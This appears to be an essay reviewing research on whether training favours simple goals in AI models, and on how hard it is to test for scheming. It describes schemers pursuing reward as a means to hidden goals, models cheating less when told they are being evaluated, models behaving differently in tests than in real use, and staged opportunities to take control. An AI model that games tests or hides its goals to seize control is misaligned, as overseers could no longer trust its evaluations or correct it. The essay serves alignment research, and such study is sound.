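In the gridworld, the experimenter writes the language that describes the goals and can rank them by complexity before training. A frontier model's goal would refer to concepts that the model learned for itself, and nobody can yet measure how simply the model could specify each one. The experiments also compare only goals that earn full reward when an agent pursues them directly, such as "red" and "striped and small". A schemer pursues reward as a means to some other goal, which doesn't have to earn any reward directly, so the simplicity argument allows for goals as remote from training as maximizing hydrogen. A maze agent with a goal like that would score badly, so these experiments can't test whether such goals have an advantage.

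A simplicity bias might even help developers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that if a pretrained model already has strong concepts related to alignment, the intended goal could be the simplest explanation of imperfect feedback. The model would then learn what its trainers meant and treat their mistakes as noise. The paper cites experiments in which a strong model taught by a weaker supervisor recovered the correct answers more reliably after unsupervised training related to the task. If the same is true of values, a bias toward simpler goals could help frontier training produce the intended one.

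Frontier systems are also trained in many stages, and the order of training can affect whether a learner keeps following a simple rule. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment in which people learned a simple rule with exceptions. At the final test, 22 percent of those who learned the simple part first still followed the rule without its exceptions, compared with 57 percent of those who started with the complex part and 30 percent of those taught in no special order. These learners were people, but Brown and Young's maze agents also kept preferences from earlier training.

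Hubinger's *Sticky goals* proposes an experiment that would test this more directly. Researchers would train an agent in the game Minecraft to build houses out of diamonds. They would then alternate between periods when the agent could not build and was rewarded only for collecting diamonds, and periods when it could do anything but got no reward. If it still built houses in the unrewarded periods, the earlier goal would have survived. One reader thought they would probably bet at ten to one that it would not. Another wanted evidence that something else, such as a skill, carries over between stages, because otherwise the loss of the goal might only mean that nothing lasts.

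Real training data are not fully ambiguous either. A simpler goal can still win in that case, because a learner may accept a slightly worse fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show that an ideal Bayesian learner prefers a simple but less accurate solution as long as

n / ln n < Δλ / Δℓ,

where n is the number of examples, Δλ is the extra complexity of the accurate solution, as measured by the local learning coefficient, and Δℓ is the amount by which its loss per example is lower. If Δλ is 10 and Δℓ is 0.001, the simple solution wins until there are about 117,000 examples. In their terms, a simple misaligned solution could win even though the data specify the aligned one perfectly, but enough data would reverse the outcome. Gradient descent may not follow this formula.

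Researchers also can't list all the goals that fit a frontier model's training. The gridworld's four unseen kinds of object left 16 conditions that fit the data, and 40 unseen kinds would leave about a trillion. Some goals are hard to rule out even when researchers have thought of them. Friedl and colleagues consider a model that learns from human judgments of whether its answers are correct. Even if every judgment in training is right, the model may learn to predict what the judge would say instead of what is true, and the two differ when a case is hard enough to fool the judge. It isn't obvious which goal has the shorter description, so a bias toward short goals gives no clear prediction of which one the model would learn.

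### When the model recognizes the test

A separating test assumes that an agent treats the test like any other situation. Unlike maze agents, frontier models have a concept of a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models picked out the evaluation 76 to 89 percent of the time. Within each closed-source family, the newest model did best. These results show that models can recognize a test when asked, but not that they act on this knowledge.

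At least one recent model seems to behave better when told it is being evaluated. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The comparison uses only one environment, and peralice calls the work tentative. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that announcing an evaluation also greatly reduced the tendency of a model's own values to bias its answers, in almost all the models shown.

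Recognizing a test does not always make a model behave better, or even differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. These models apparently responded to what they thought the test was for.

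Developers' own reports don't show how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but didn't report the direction or size of the change in behavior.

If a frontier model in a separating test goes to the blue object that is striped and small, it may have the goal of reaching such objects, or it may have guessed that the experimenter wants to see it choose that one. An experimenter can run the same test with several stated purposes and check whether the choice changes. Reading the model's output for signs of suspicion isn't enough. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models differed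 between test prompts and ordinary ones, but at least 93.9 percent of each model's outputs showed no awareness of a test. They also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

Developers can also look at behavior outside formal tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment. But the decisive evidence about a scheming model would be how it acts when it has a real opportunity to take control, and developers cannot safely offer one. They can stage a fake opportunity, but the result is informative only if the model believes the opportunity is real.

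### The best case on each side

Small networks cannot hide their goals from an experimenter. Carlsmith recommends studying the components of scheming separately, in models that don't yet understand their situation, partly because full schemers would interfere with the research. If researchers wait for models that could scheme, the models' behavior may be much less reliable evidence of their goals.

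Toy experiments can also refute universal claims. One well-controlled counterexample, even in a small network, would refute the claim that gradient descent always finds the shortest program that fits the data. The networks that tended to learn wider bands rather than narrower ones, although the two programs were equally long, already count against that claim. Small experiments can also reveal mechanisms, such as when a network learns one rule first and this leaves no errors for a second rule to correct. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues compare AI development to the history of steam engines. Engineers built useful ones by trial and error, but needed thermodynamics to make them safe at extreme pressures and temperatures.

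A skeptic can reply that these experiments describe only small networks. Dropout, the activation function and the random seed have each changed which rule a network learned, so there may be no general preference to extrapolate. Carlsmith describes a scale of evidence, from least to most realistic: showing that a model is capable of a behavior, producing it artificially, finding it after normal training, and finding it despite training meant to prevent it. Experiments that use a deliberately ambiguous training set are at the artificial end. Researchers also cannot rank a frontier model's possible goals by length, so they could not use even a law about short goals that held for every network to predict which goal the model would learn.

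Skeptics have a strong case against predicting a frontier model's goal from a preference seen in mazes. Their case is weaker against a mechanism that yields numerical predictions, because researchers can test those on increasingly large models. Suppose each extra bit of complexity had the same effect on the odds of learning a goal in models ranging from a million to several billion parameters. Skeptics would then need a reason to expect the effect to disappear in larger models. If the effect instead shrank steadily as models grew, anyone claiming that it matters in a frontier model would have to explain why.

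### What would a negative result refute?

If a careful experiment found that agents choose the shorter and longer goals equally often, that would be strong evidence against the claim that training in general favors goals with short descriptions, at least in the chosen language. It would also weaken Hubinger's argument about the case where the path of training doesn't matter, because that argument relies on such a preference. Training could still favor goals that are simple by another measure, since a network may favor rules with low sensitivity however long their programs are.

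The experiment might also miss a small bias that would matter between goals that differ more in length. With 100 agents split 50 to 50, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent. If the true share is 60 percent and the goals differ by 6 bits, the same bias per bit would give odds of about 29 to 1 over a 50-bit difference. If the tested goals differed by 18 bits, the same split would limit those odds to about 3 to 1. A negative result is therefore much more convincing when the tested goals differ greatly in length.

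Even a convincing negative result would leave other arguments for scheming in place. Carlsmith's hazy counting argument relies on the number of goals that could lead to scheming and does not require each one to be simple. Hubinger's separate analysis of path dependence starts from proxies that a model learns early, regardless of why it learned them. A model might also acquire long-term goals because its developers train it on long tasks.

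If the preference disappeared only when the experimenter equalized salience, the likely explanation would be that agents adopt goals related to whatever stood out in training. That would make a goal like maximizing hydrogen less plausible. It wouldn't rule out a schemer that pursues gold indefinitely after training on gold coins. But as Carlsmith points out, the intended goal and the reward are also prominent in training, so the same bias would favor them.
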